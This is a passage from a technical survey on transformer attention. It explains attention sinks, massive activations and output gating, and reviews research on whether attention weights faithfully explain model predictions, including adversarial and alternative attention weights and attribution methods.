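Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks worked almost as well as keeping them, so the model depended on having tokens in those positions, but their content mattered little. Removing the first tokens raised perplexity from 9.59 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 12.12 to 17.90 in Falcon-7B.

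Several models ran stably on texts of up to 4 million tokens when the first four tokens were kept in the cache. Xiao and colleagues measured distances between tokens by their positions in the cache rather than in the original text, so the distances stayed within the range used in training. The method doesn't lengthen the model's memory, because the model can no longer attend to tokens that have left the cache.

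The collapse makes sense because a head's attention weights must sum to 1. If a first token with 80% of the weight is removed, every other weight becomes five times as large, and a head that was contributing very little now has a much larger output.

### A way for a head to do nothing

The usual explanation is that attending to the first token lets a head contribute almost nothing. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, but its output is almost zero if most of the weight falls on a token whose value vector is close to zero. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), Fu, Zeng and colleagues found the same in several models, and also found that setting the first token's value vectors to exactly zero hardly affected performance.

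They also show that the sink works like a volume control. If the first token's value is zero, the head's output at position i is

zᵢ = (1 − αᵢ₁) Σⱼ α̃ᵢⱼ vⱼ

where the sum runs over the other tokens and α̃ᵢⱼ are their weights, rescaled to sum to 1. The factor 1 − αᵢ₁ sets how much the head contributes. It also responds to the text. Suppose that the first token has a score of 7 and 100 other tokens have a score of 0. The first token gets 92% of the weight, and the head is nearly silent. If one of the other tokens now matches the query with a score of 10, it gets 95% and the first token's share falls to 5%.

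The Gemma head that detects apostrophes behaves this way. In one example, Barbero and colleagues found that the start token had the head's shortest value vector and the apostrophe had its longest. The head therefore changes the residual stream substantially when it detects an apostrophe and very little otherwise.

Any token with a small value vector could serve this purpose in principle. Xiao and colleagues suggest that models learn to use the first token because the causal mask makes it visible from every later position.

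### Do sinks stop tokens from blending together?

Barbero and colleagues accept that sinks let heads do nothing, and ask why a model would need so many inactive heads. They argue that attention repeatedly averages information from different tokens, so in a deep model with a long text, the vectors at different positions could become too similar to tell apart. Sinks would slow this down.

Their argument follows a small change in one token through the network. The change can reach a later position along many paths, each of which passes through one position per layer. They bound its effect after L layers by

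effect of token i on position j ≤ Cᴸ · Σ (products of the weights along each path from i to j)

where C limits how strongly any layer can amplify a change, and the weights combine all heads of a layer and include the residual connection. If most attention goes to the first token, the weights between other tokens are small and their products smaller still. The bound leaves out one effect, that the change can also alter the attention weights themselves.

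To test this in Gemma 7B, researchers replaced a single word, such as "greatest" with "best", and measured how much the vectors at other positions changed. The change spread much further without the start token than with it. This supports the claim that sinks limit mixing in a trained model. It is weaker evidence that models develop sinks for this reason, since deleting a token the model relies on could also disrupt the model in other ways.

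The theory also predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and Barbero and colleagues report support for both. But the training experiments by Sun and colleagues fit the prediction about text length poorly. The sink rate was 46.3% with a maximum training length of 1,024 tokens and 46.0% with 4,096. When Sun and colleagues excluded at least the first 1,024 positions from the training loss, the sink rate fell to 13% or less. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads attend to nearby tokens, by giving them a way to avoid attending to distant ones.

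### How the first token becomes a sink

Sun and colleagues trace attention sinks to *massive activations*, which are values in a few components of the residual stream at a few tokens that can be thousands of times larger than normal. In Llama 2 7B, they appear in the second of 32 layers and disappear near the end.

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is exactly 1 in every head. Attention therefore applies the same matrix to this token in every text. Training can shape this matrix to push the token's vector in a particular direction s, whatever the word is. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first, but rarely elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks can also develop them elsewhere, because in early layers they attend mostly to themselves.

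Next, an early feed-forward part amplifies vectors that point along s. In Llama models, this part multiplies two linear functions of its input:

FFN(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. For the affected tokens, the output in a spiking component k is roughly

yₖ ≈ λₖ (s · x)²

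with a very large λₖ. An input that is twice as well aligned with s produces an output four times as large. The residual stream then preserves these values, since the following layers add far smaller ones, until a late layer adds similar values with the opposite sign.

The normalisation before each attention part turns the spike into a standard signal. It divides a vector by its length and multiplies it by √d, where d is the number of components. For two invented vectors with four components each:

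(1000, −500, 2, 1) → (1.789, −0.894, 0.004, 0.002)

(2000, −1000, −3, 4) → (1.789, −0.894, −0.003, 0.004)

The components that distinguished the two tokens are now close to zero. Because the spikes always have nearly the same proportions, the normalised vector is almost the same for every token with these spikes, in every text, and so is its key. A head can then learn queries that match this fixed key better than the keys of ordinary tokens. Heads that learn such queries become sink heads.

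This account fits an earlier observation by Xiao and colleagues. In Llama-2-7B, heads in the first two layers attended mainly to recent tokens, while heads in all later layers attended heavily to the first token. The spike arises at the end of the second layer, so attention can first use it in the third.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute the step that treats SiLU as leaving its input almost unchanged. This approximation held in only one of the six models they examined, Llama-2-7B. They found instead that a single component of the feed-forward part's input triggers the spike. In Llama-3.2-1B, this is component 894. It averaged about 8.8 at the first token, and in one example its values at the other tokens ranged from −0.8 to 1.0. Random vectors with a large value in this component also produced massive activations, but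 vectors with a large value in either of two other components did not.

### Do massive activations cause sinks?

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), Shi, Wang and colleagues argue that massive activations cause attention sinks, and that sinks result more from the near-constant vector these activations produce than from the softmax. However, they observed a sink in the layer where the massive activations first appear. The feed-forward part of that layer produces the activations after attention has run, so they cannot have caused this sink. Shi, Wang and colleagues suggest that the first token's vector had already become rigid.

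In a more direct test, Mao and colleagues fed ten sentences to Llama-3.2-1B and changed only component 894 at the first token, just before the feed-forward part that creates the spike. When they made its value negative enough, the massive activations disappeared, and the first token's share of attention in the next layer fell from 0.89 to 0.46. The spike therefore accounts for much of the sink in that layer. Part of the remaining attention is unavoidable, because early tokens have few others to attend to. In a sentence of 20 tokens, evenly spread attention would still give the first token an average share of 0.18.

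Sun and colleagues reached a different conclusion by training new models instead of altering one that was already trained. They trained these 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens.

| Training variant | Sink rate | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalisation after each attention and feed-forward part | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
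| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 42.0% | 92 | 10.0 |
| A bounded function of each component instead of normalisation | 61.0% | 153 | 10.0 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 42,365 | 10.1 |

Spikes and sinks can each occur without the other. The three changes to the normalisation greatly reduced the spikes while the sinks remained, and changing which positions counted in the loss produced enormous spikes but few sinks.

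These findings are compatible. A standard model such as Llama-3.2-1B learns to build its sinks with massive activations, so suppressing them after training weakens the sinks. The retrained models couldn't form large spikes during training and learned another way to make the first token stand out, which shows that transformers can form sinks without massive activations.

Causation may also run the other way during training, from attention sinks to massive activations. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) describes this proposal, which comes from Chen and Yao. When many later positions attend to the first token, gradients from all of them flow back to its value vector, and the massive activations would be a response to this concentrated gradient. In a model with 410 million parameters, Kim and colleagues found that the gradient at the first token's value was 25 times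 the average at other tokens. This confirms that the gradient is concentrated there, but not that the concentration produces massive activations.

### Giving heads another way to do nothing

If heads use sinks to keep their output small, a model with a better way to do this shouldn't need them. The learned bias in OpenAI's gpt-oss models provides one, because it takes up attention weight but has no value vector. Fu and colleagues found no sink at the first token in models with this design.

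An earlier test suggests that the size of the extra term matters. Xiao and colleagues trained two models with 160 million parameters each, one with a fixed 1 added to the softmax denominator and the other with a learned sink token at the start of every text. The model with the fixed 1 still relied on its first tokens, and its perplexity rose from 18 to over 29,000 when none of them were in the cache. The other model needed no first tokens besides its sink token to reach a perplexity of 18.01.

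Qiu and colleagues instead added a gate after the weighted sum. For each head, the layer computes

z′ᵢ = σ(W_G xᵢ) ⊙ zᵢ

where σ squeezes every component into the range from 0 to 1, and xᵢ is the normalised residual stream at the current position. A head can now attend wherever it likes and still output almost nothing. The table compares several versions of the gate in the 15-billion-parameter model, each trained on 400 billion tokens. The activation column gives the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers.

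| Gate | Weight on first token | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate for each component and head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the values, before the weighted sum | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| Learned but independent of the text | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
| Limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

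A gate on the values reduced the massive activations by 88%, but the first token still got almost 30% of the attention weight. Such a gate depends on the token that supplies the information, not on the token that receives it. It therefore can't turn a head off for one receiving token and leave it on for another, so a sink is still useful for that. A gate shared by all heads similarly can't turn off one head while leaving another on.

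Removing sinks also can't explain most of the improvement in perplexity, because the shared gate achieved 85% of the best gate's gain while leaving most of the sink in place. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets a head compute more than a weighted sum multiplied by a matrix.

Sun and colleagues confirmed the main effect in their own models, where gates for each component cut the sink rate from 46.0% to 4.5% with almost no change in perplexity. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, could not reproduce it, but their models had only about a million parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next already has output gates, and Rizwan and colleagues report that the latent-attention layers of Kimi K3 do too.

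Gates don't necessarily make idle heads useful, though. Fu and colleagues measured how much each head contributed in Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Next, and found that in all three some heads were consistently active while many others contributed little.

### Does removing sinks cost performance?

Shi and colleagues say that it does, and recommend weakening sinks without eliminating them. Their method blanks some components of the first token's vector before the vector enters the attention part. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, blanking 10% of the components raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 53.8 to 54.3. Blanking all of them lowered the score to 27.7, close to the 25 expected from guessing.

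That collapse resembles the one in the streaming experiment, since in both cases the model suddenly lost something it had learned to depend on. When Shi and colleagues blanked all the components during fine-tuning as well, the model recovered most of the loss on MMLU, scoring 52.4. It did worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scoring 14.6 instead of 20.3. Adding output gates only at the fine-tuning stage also lowered the MMLU score, to 49.5 compared with 53.6 for ordinary fine-tuning.

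Qiu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues trained models with gates from the start, and these models did at least as well as ordinary ones. The disagreement therefore seems to be mostly about timing, since removing sinks from a finished model is harmful, but a model trained with gates throughout doesn't need to develop sinks. These results are also consistent with the theory that sinks limit mixing, because a closed gate limits it too.

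The benefits of gating are clearest on texts longer than those used in training. Qiu and colleagues trained models with and without gates on texts of 32,000 tokens, then extended them to 128,000 with YaRN. On RULER, a set of long-text tests, the models scored 79.8 with gates and 79.5 without at 32,000 tokens before the extension. At 128,000 tokens after the extension, they scored 58.8 with gates and 31.7 without. Qiu and colleagues hypothesize that the gap at 128,000 tokens arises because YaRN changes the attention scores that sinks depend on but leaves the gates alone.

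### What a sink looks like in a heat map

In a plot of attention weights, a sink appears as a bright column at the first token, and sometimes at full stops or line breaks. This column can mislead because the plot leaves out the length of the value vectors. A first token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.05 contributes less than a quarter as much as a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2.

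Even if the sink's value vector were longer, it would carry little information about the first word. After normalisation, the sink's hidden state is nearly the same whatever that word is, so the head receives almost the same value vector in every text.

Leaving out the first column and rescaling the others to sum to 1 creates a different problem, because it discards the sink's weight, which shows how little the head is doing. In the earlier example with 100 irrelevant tokens, the remaining 8% of the weight would become 100%, and a head that contributes almost nothing would look as active as any other.

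Models with output gates have no such column, but plots of their attention weights can also mislead because they don't include the gates. In the best version by Qiu and colleagues, the gates had an average value of only 0.116, so they suppressed most of what the heads had collected. A head may therefore appear to focus sharply on one word while passing on almost nothing from it.

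## Do attention weights explain a model's prediction?

Researchers have used plots of attention weights both to describe individual heads and to explain why a model gave a particular answer. Whether the weights can explain an answer depends on what counts as an explanation.

An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and *plausible* if people find it convincing. Suppose a model rates a film review as negative because the text ends with "2/10". A heat map that highlights the word "waste" would be plausible but not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because faithfulness can matter legally.

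Most of the experiments in the dispute of 2019 used small recurrent classifiers rather than transformers. In a typical model, two recurrent networks read the text, one in each direction, and together produce a hidden state hₜ for every word t. This encoder is called a BiLSTM. A single attention layer then averages the hidden states, and an output layer turns the average into a probability:

ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ) = σ(Σₜ αₜ(θ · hₜ))

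Here θ is a vector of learned parameters and σ maps the score to the range from 0 to 1. Each word contributes its attention weight αₜ times θ · hₜ to the score, but a heat map shows only αₜ. These classifiers should be easier to explain than a transformer, because they have only one set of attention weights and only the output layer comes after it.

### Attention and other measures of importance

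In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained such models to classify texts, answer questions about a passage, and decide whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the leave-one-out score. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output when the word is deleted.

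To compare two rankings of the same words, they used Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / (all pairs)

τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. At τ = 0.4, the two rankings put 70% of pairs in the same order. The table gives the average τ between attention and each measure, or a range where the average differed between predicted classes. The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

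| Task | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Separate words, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Messages about hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

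In the BiLSTM models, attention agreed only weakly with either measure. It agreed much better in the model that treats words separately, which suggests that the encoder causes the weak agreement. The hidden state at "waste" may already contain information from the whole review when the attention layer weights it.

Low correlations alone don't show that attention is wrong. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are ground truth, and that a long text has many irrelevant words whose ranking is arbitrary, which lowers τ. But this noise should also have lowered the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than the correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores.

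Later work makes this evidence look weaker. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the debate, describes a study by Neely and colleagues that compared attention with five other explanation methods. The methods agreed only slightly at best. Poor agreement between attention and another method therefore shows that the two are not interchangeable, but not which is less faithful.

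### Shuffled and adversarial weights

In their other experiments, Jain and Wallace changed the weights directly. They left the hidden states as they were, shuffled the weights among the words 100 times, and recorded the median change in the output. For one film review that called the film "a waste of time", the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive and put a large weight on "waste". Shuffling the weights changed this probability by a median of only 0.006. The changes were also small for other texts, even when one word had originally received most of the weight.

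They then searched for weights α̃ that differed as much as possible from the original weights α but gave nearly the same output:

maximise JSD(α̃, α), subject to |ŷ(α̃) − ŷ(α)| ≤ 0.01

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for two sets of weights that fall on entirely different words. For question answering, where there are more possible answers, Jain and Wallace allowed the prediction to change by up to 0.05. The search often found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to the maximum. For the review above, it found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and left the probability at 0.01. Since "waste" and "was" can't both be the main reason for the prediction, they consider it misleading to present either heat map as the explanation.

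The formula for ŷ shows how this can happen. Suppose that a text has three words and that only "waste" has any evidence, so the values of θ · hₜ are 0, 0 and −4.6. The output is 0.01 if all the weight is on "waste" but 0.18 if the weights are equal. Now suppose that the encoder has spread the evidence, so that θ · hₜ is −4.6 at every word. The score is then

Σₜ αₜ · (−4.6) = −4.6

for any weights that sum to 1, and the output is always 0.01. Real hidden states are less uniform, but Mohankumar and colleagues, whose work Bastings and Filippova summarise, did observe that those of recurrent networks tend to be very similar.

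The hospital notes were an exception, because changing the attention weights usually changed the output considerably when the model predicted diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in these notes determine the prediction, so it changes sharply when the model no longer attends to them.

### How many words must go before the decision changes?

A weaker claim is that attention correctly ranks the hidden states by importance to the prediction, whatever words they contain information about. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this with models that sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, choosing among five or ten classes. They erased a hidden state by setting its attention weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1, and ran the output layer again.

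Some of their models attended first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. In the recurrent versions, erasing the sentence with the highest weight nearly always changed the output more than erasing a random one. But it changed the predicted class in only about 9–14% of texts, even though most texts had ten sentences or fewer. This is probably partly because the texts were redundant. A question about sport, for example, may contain several sentences that each identify the topic.

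Serrano and Smith therefore erased items one after another until the class changed. With a good ranking, few erasures should be enough to change it. They compared four rankings: random order, attention weight, gradient, and the product of gradient and weight. The gradient is the derivative of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight. In the simple classifier above, it is proportional to θ · hₜ, the factor that a heat map leaves out.

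Erasing in order of attention weight usually changed the predicted class sooner than erasing in random order, but often much later than erasing in order of gradient. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than the attention ranking for over half of the texts. In all 16, the gradient ranking was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking was. Ranking by the product of gradient and attention weight often needed slightly fewer erasures still. When models attended directly to the words of a text, usually hundreds of them, the class often changed only after a large share of the words had been erased, including many with tiny weights. A list that long is too much for a person to take in as an explanation, even if it is faithful.

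The encoder again made a large difference. Decisions changed much sooner with convolutional encoders, where each word's vector draws on only two neighbours on either side, than with recurrent ones. Decisions changed soonest in models with no encoder, and in those models ranking by attention worked about as well as ranking by the gradient, or better. This supports the idea that recurrent encoders spread evidence across the text.

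Serrano and Smith point out that checking whether the predicted class changes would be a poor test for a language model, because it has so many possible outputs that almost any change to the attention weights could alter the most likely one.

### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the finding of low correlations but object to the experiments with altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the hidden states, using parameters trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace removed this dependence and chose new weights separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 words, so it would be surprising if a search that can adjust 179 weights failed to find different ones that keep a single probability the same.

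Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing *the* explanation. If the aim is plausibility, several explanations can be acceptable at once, and only people can judge them. This argument suits a review that contains both "waste" and "boring", because two heat maps could each highlight one of these words and both show good evidence. It doesn't justify a map that highlights "was", because a reader sees only the word, even though the hidden state at that position may contain the evidence.

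Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests on text classification. In the first, they fixed all the weights to be equal and retrained the models to see whether the tasks needed attention. They measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The score fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles about world affairs or business, and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the messages about hockey or baseball. It fell further on the hospital notes about diabetes, from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the news and sport tasks from their other tests because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This weakens some of the earlier evidence, because the lowest correlations Jain and Wallace found came from the hockey and baseball messages.

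In the second test, they trained eight models from different random starting parameters and compared their attention weights. The weights were similar across models for short sentences from film reviews but differed widely for notes about patients without diabetes. It is therefore less remarkable when a search finds very different weights for those notes, since ordinary retraining can also produce them.

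The third test imposed the weights from a trained model on a simpler classifier that processes each word without its context. Weights that pick out useful words should help this classifier. The table gives the classifier's F1 scores. The adversarial weights in the last row come from the fourth test.

| Weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
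| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the trained BiLSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple classifier did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights contain information about which words matter for the task. This is not quite evidence of faithfulness, because a different classifier can make good use of those words even if the original model did not rely on them.

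In the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the first model's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, its loss was

|ŷ₂ − ŷ₁| − λ KL(α₂ ‖ α₁)

where KL is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and a larger λ rewards more difference. The second model has to compute its weights with one set of parameters for all texts, so it can't choose them freely for each one.

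Such models were harder to find than the weights in the original search, but they exist. On film reviews, one had an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum of 0.69, and an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original model. On diabetes, a similar divergence lowered the F1 score to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace considerably exaggerated how easily attention can be manipulated, but confirm that manipulation is possible for some tasks.

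The simple classifier performed poorly with the adversarial weights, and on film reviews it did much worse than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter count this in favour of ordinary attention, since its weights are more useful than the adversarial ones. But the result also shows that heat maps can mislead, because the adversarial model classified reviews as well as the original while its weights highlighted words that were of little use on their own.

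Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) also found support for attention as an explanation in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing a hidden state reduces uncertainty about the output. They grouped the hidden states by attention rank, with the most attended state of every text in one group, the second most attended in the next, and so on. Then they checked whether the groups with more attention also had more mutual information with the output.

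The rank correlation averaged 0.80 for additive attention, an older kind that scores positions with a small network, but only 0.45 for the scaled dot-product attention that transformers use. These figures describe groups across a whole data set, so they don't show that the most attended state is the most informative in any particular text. They also concern hidden states rather than input words.

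### Different weights with exactly the same output

In a transformer, the weights of a head can differ completely without changing its output at all, and no search is needed to show this. Suppose that a head has the values v₁ = (2, 0), v₂ = (0, 2) and v₃ = (1, 1), so that v₃ is the midpoint of the other two. Then

0.5 · v₁ + 0.5 · v₂ + 0 · v₃ = (1, 1)

0 · v₁ + 0 · v₂ + 1 · v₃ = (1, 1)

The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 1) fall on entirely different tokens but give the same output, so no later part of the model could distinguish them. A softmax can't produce weights of exactly zero, but it can come arbitrarily close.

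This doesn't require a lucky midpoint if the text is long enough. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, looked for changes xⱼ to the weights that leave both their sum and the head's output the same:

Σⱼ xⱼ = 0 and Σⱼ xⱼvⱼ = 0

If the values have dᵥ components, these are dᵥ + 1 equations for n unknowns, where n is the number of tokens available to the query. Nonzero solutions exist whenever n is greater than dᵥ + 1. The values in BERT's heads have 64 components, so the weights are never unique for texts of more than 65 tokens. In GPT-3, the values have 128 components, so if 1,000 tokens are available to a query, the weights could change in at least 871 independent directions without affecting the head's output.

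The new weights cannot be negative, which limits how far they can move in each direction. Softmax weights are always positive, so they can move somewhat, but perhaps very little if nearly all the weight is on one token. The proof therefore guarantees that other weights exist, but not that they would look different in a heat map.

In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that a head can't produce every set of weights. The head computes its scores from queries and keys with dₖ components, so the full table of scores has a rank of at most dₖ. If the keys stay fixed, only the query's dₖ components can vary, and keeping the output the same imposes dᵥ conditions on them. When dₖ and dᵥ are both 64, the weights usually can't change gradually without changing the output.

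Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they constructed 1,000 alternative tables of weights using the method Brunner and colleagues describe. Every table would have required a higher rank than the head's 64-component keys allow. This doesn't prove that the actual weights are unique, because random constructions could miss the alternatives that a head can produce. Bhardwaj and colleagues still regard ordinary weights as potentially non-unique, and they recommend smaller keys. On the reviews, a one-layer transformer was correct 88.4% of the time with one-component keys and 80.3% with 64-component keys, another sign that a model can do such tasks with little use of attention.

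Brunner and colleagues proposed *effective attention*, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In the example with the midpoint, that part is always a multiple of (1, 1, −2), and subtracting it turns both sets of weights into (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). In BERT, raw and effective attention differed more on longer texts. The middle layers' large raw weights on the separator token disappeared in effective attention, which fits earlier suggestions that heads attend to this token when their function does not apply. Sun and Marasović also found less emphasis on the separator in BERT, and they recommend effective attention for studying what a model does (*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, 2021).

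The result is unique, but it no longer describes where the head attended. Effective weights of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) don't show whether the head attended to token 3 alone or to tokens 1 and 2. Effective weights can also be negative, which makes them hard to interpret as shares. For example, the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) reduce to about (0.82, −0.15, 0.33).

In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) claim to have solved this problem with a variant called efficient attention. It subtracts only changes that sum to zero, so the remaining weights always sum to 1, and they offer a proof that none can be negative. The proof must contain an error, because (1, 1, −2) in the example already sums to zero, so their method gives the same negative weight, −0.15.

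Even if the weights were unique, they would not link the output to individual input words, because later layers attend to vectors that already mix several tokens. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to the vectors inside BERT. The token at a given position usually contributed more than any other token to the vector at that position, but its share fell with every layer. Labeling a position on an attention plot with its input word, such as "keys", therefore becomes less accurate in later layers.

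### Should one use another method instead?

Bastings and Filippova think much of the debate overlooks the simpler question of why people use attention as an explanation when input-attribution methods, also called saliency methods, exist for the same purpose. Most people who use attention this way want to know which input tokens mattered most for a prediction, and they are usually developers who need a faithful answer. Input-attribution methods take into account the whole computation from the input embeddings to the output, while attention weights describe one step in the middle. It also seems odd to judge attention by how well it agrees with gradients when one could use the gradients themselves.

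A common attribution method multiplies the gradient by the input. If f is the output and xᵢ the embedding of token i, the token's score is

∇ₓᵢ f · xᵢ

This can fail when the output has levelled off. Suppose f rises linearly from 0 to 1 as a one-component input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 3 the gradient is 0, so the method gives the input a score of 0, even though setting x to 0 would reduce f to 0. *Integrated gradients* avoids this by averaging the gradient over the path from a neutral input to the real one. If the neutral input is 0, the gradient is 1 over the first third of the path and 0 over the rest, so its average is 1/3 and the score is 1/3 · 3 = 1.

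Another method, layer-wise relevance propagation, distributes the output backwards through the layers according to fixed rules. Occlusion ablates each input token in turn, which requires one run of the model for each token plus one for the full text. The gradient method needs only one forward and one backward pass, so reading attention weights instead saves little computation.

Bastings and Filippova don't endorse any particular method. Blanking a token can create an input unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may drop because the input is strange rather than because the token is important. Some attribution methods have proved unreliable. A list of scores, one per token, can't show how tokens interact, so it explains a prediction only in a narrow sense.

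Their advice also applies to tasks that depend heavily on attention. Translation quality drops sharply when all attention weights are equal, so the weights clearly affect the output. But Ding and colleagues, whom Bastings and Filippova cite, found that attribution methods matched words with their translations better than attention did. Bahdanau and colleagues had first plotted attention weights for this task.

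### What people make of heat maps

Tests of plausibility need human judges. In a study that Bibal and colleagues summarise, people judged whether the three words with the highest attention weights were relevant to a prediction, and their judgements agreed closely. In another, people marked the words that were important for classifying a text, and their choices matched the attention of recurrent models fairly well. But a third study found that models often gave a lot of attention to punctuation, which few readers would accept as a reason for a prediction. A model can also be trained so that its attention weights hide what it relies on.

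Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether heat maps help people understand a model. They divided 180 people without a background in AI into nine groups and showed them how a network classified pictures of birds. One group saw only the predictions, and the others also saw one of eight kinds of explanation. The participants then predicted which images the network would classify correctly.

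People who saw heat maps did no better than those who saw no explanation. Two other kinds of explanation helped. One showed how much a concept such as stripes contributed to the prediction, and the other showed what change to an image would have led to a different answer. Participants also rated the usefulness of the explanations from 0 to 9. The five kinds of heat map scored between 1.5 and 2.1, and the three other kinds of explanation scored between 6.1 and 7.4.

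Despite its title, the study provides little evidence about attention weights, because its network was convolutional and had no attention layers. Akula and Zhu use "attention" for any heat map that highlights parts of an image. One of their five kinds of map came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bastings and Filippova list among the alternatives to attention. If the result also holds for text, it is a problem for highlighting in general, and even a faithful map might not help people predict what a model will do.

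### What each side established

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, established that in recurrent classifiers, a large attention weight on a word is not enough to show that the prediction depended on that word. Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that anyone looking for the one faithful account of a prediction should be cautious. They also established that learned weights are not arbitrary, that a trained model can't produce every set of weights a search can find, and that tasks that hardly need attention are poor tests of attention.

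Jain and Wallace concede that the attention layer may be unlikely to produce their adversarial weights, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations. The remaining disagreement is mainly over the burden of proof. Jain and Wallace would not treat attention as an explanation unless someone has shown that it is faithful, while Wiegreffe and Pinter would have researchers test its faithfulness for each model and task. None of these experiments involved large language models or later attribution methods that combine attention weights with other information.

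## Can attention weights be corrected to show which tokens mattered?

In a transformer with many layers, an attention weight can misrepresent a token's importance for four reasons. Value vectors differ in length, positions soon hold information from other tokens, later layers may amplify a head's output or leave it unused, and some heads affect a prediction far more than others. Researchers have developed corrections for each of these problems.

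### Counting the length of the values

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, replaced the weight αᵢⱼ with the length of the vector that token j contributes to the head's output. Leaving out a constant term, this is

‖αᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ‖

In BERT, the tokens with the largest weights often contributed little by this measure. For the separator token, the rank correlation between its weight and the length of its transformed vector W_O W_V xⱼ was −0.69, so heads that attended to it strongly tended to give it a short vector. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06. This supports Clark and colleagues' idea that a head attends to the separator when its usual function doesn't apply. BERT also gave common words shorter vectors but not smaller weights, a difference that a heat map of the weights can't show.

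The correction also improved word alignment in a German-to-English translation model. Kobayashi and colleagues linked each word the decoder had just received to one source word and compared the links with human annotations. In the best layer, choosing the source word with the largest weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, and choosing the one with the longest contribution gave 25.0%. The lower rate also beat a gradient-based method by Ding and colleagues, whose work Bastings and Filippova had cited in arguing against attention as an explanation. The alignment program GIZA++ was still better, at 21.0%.

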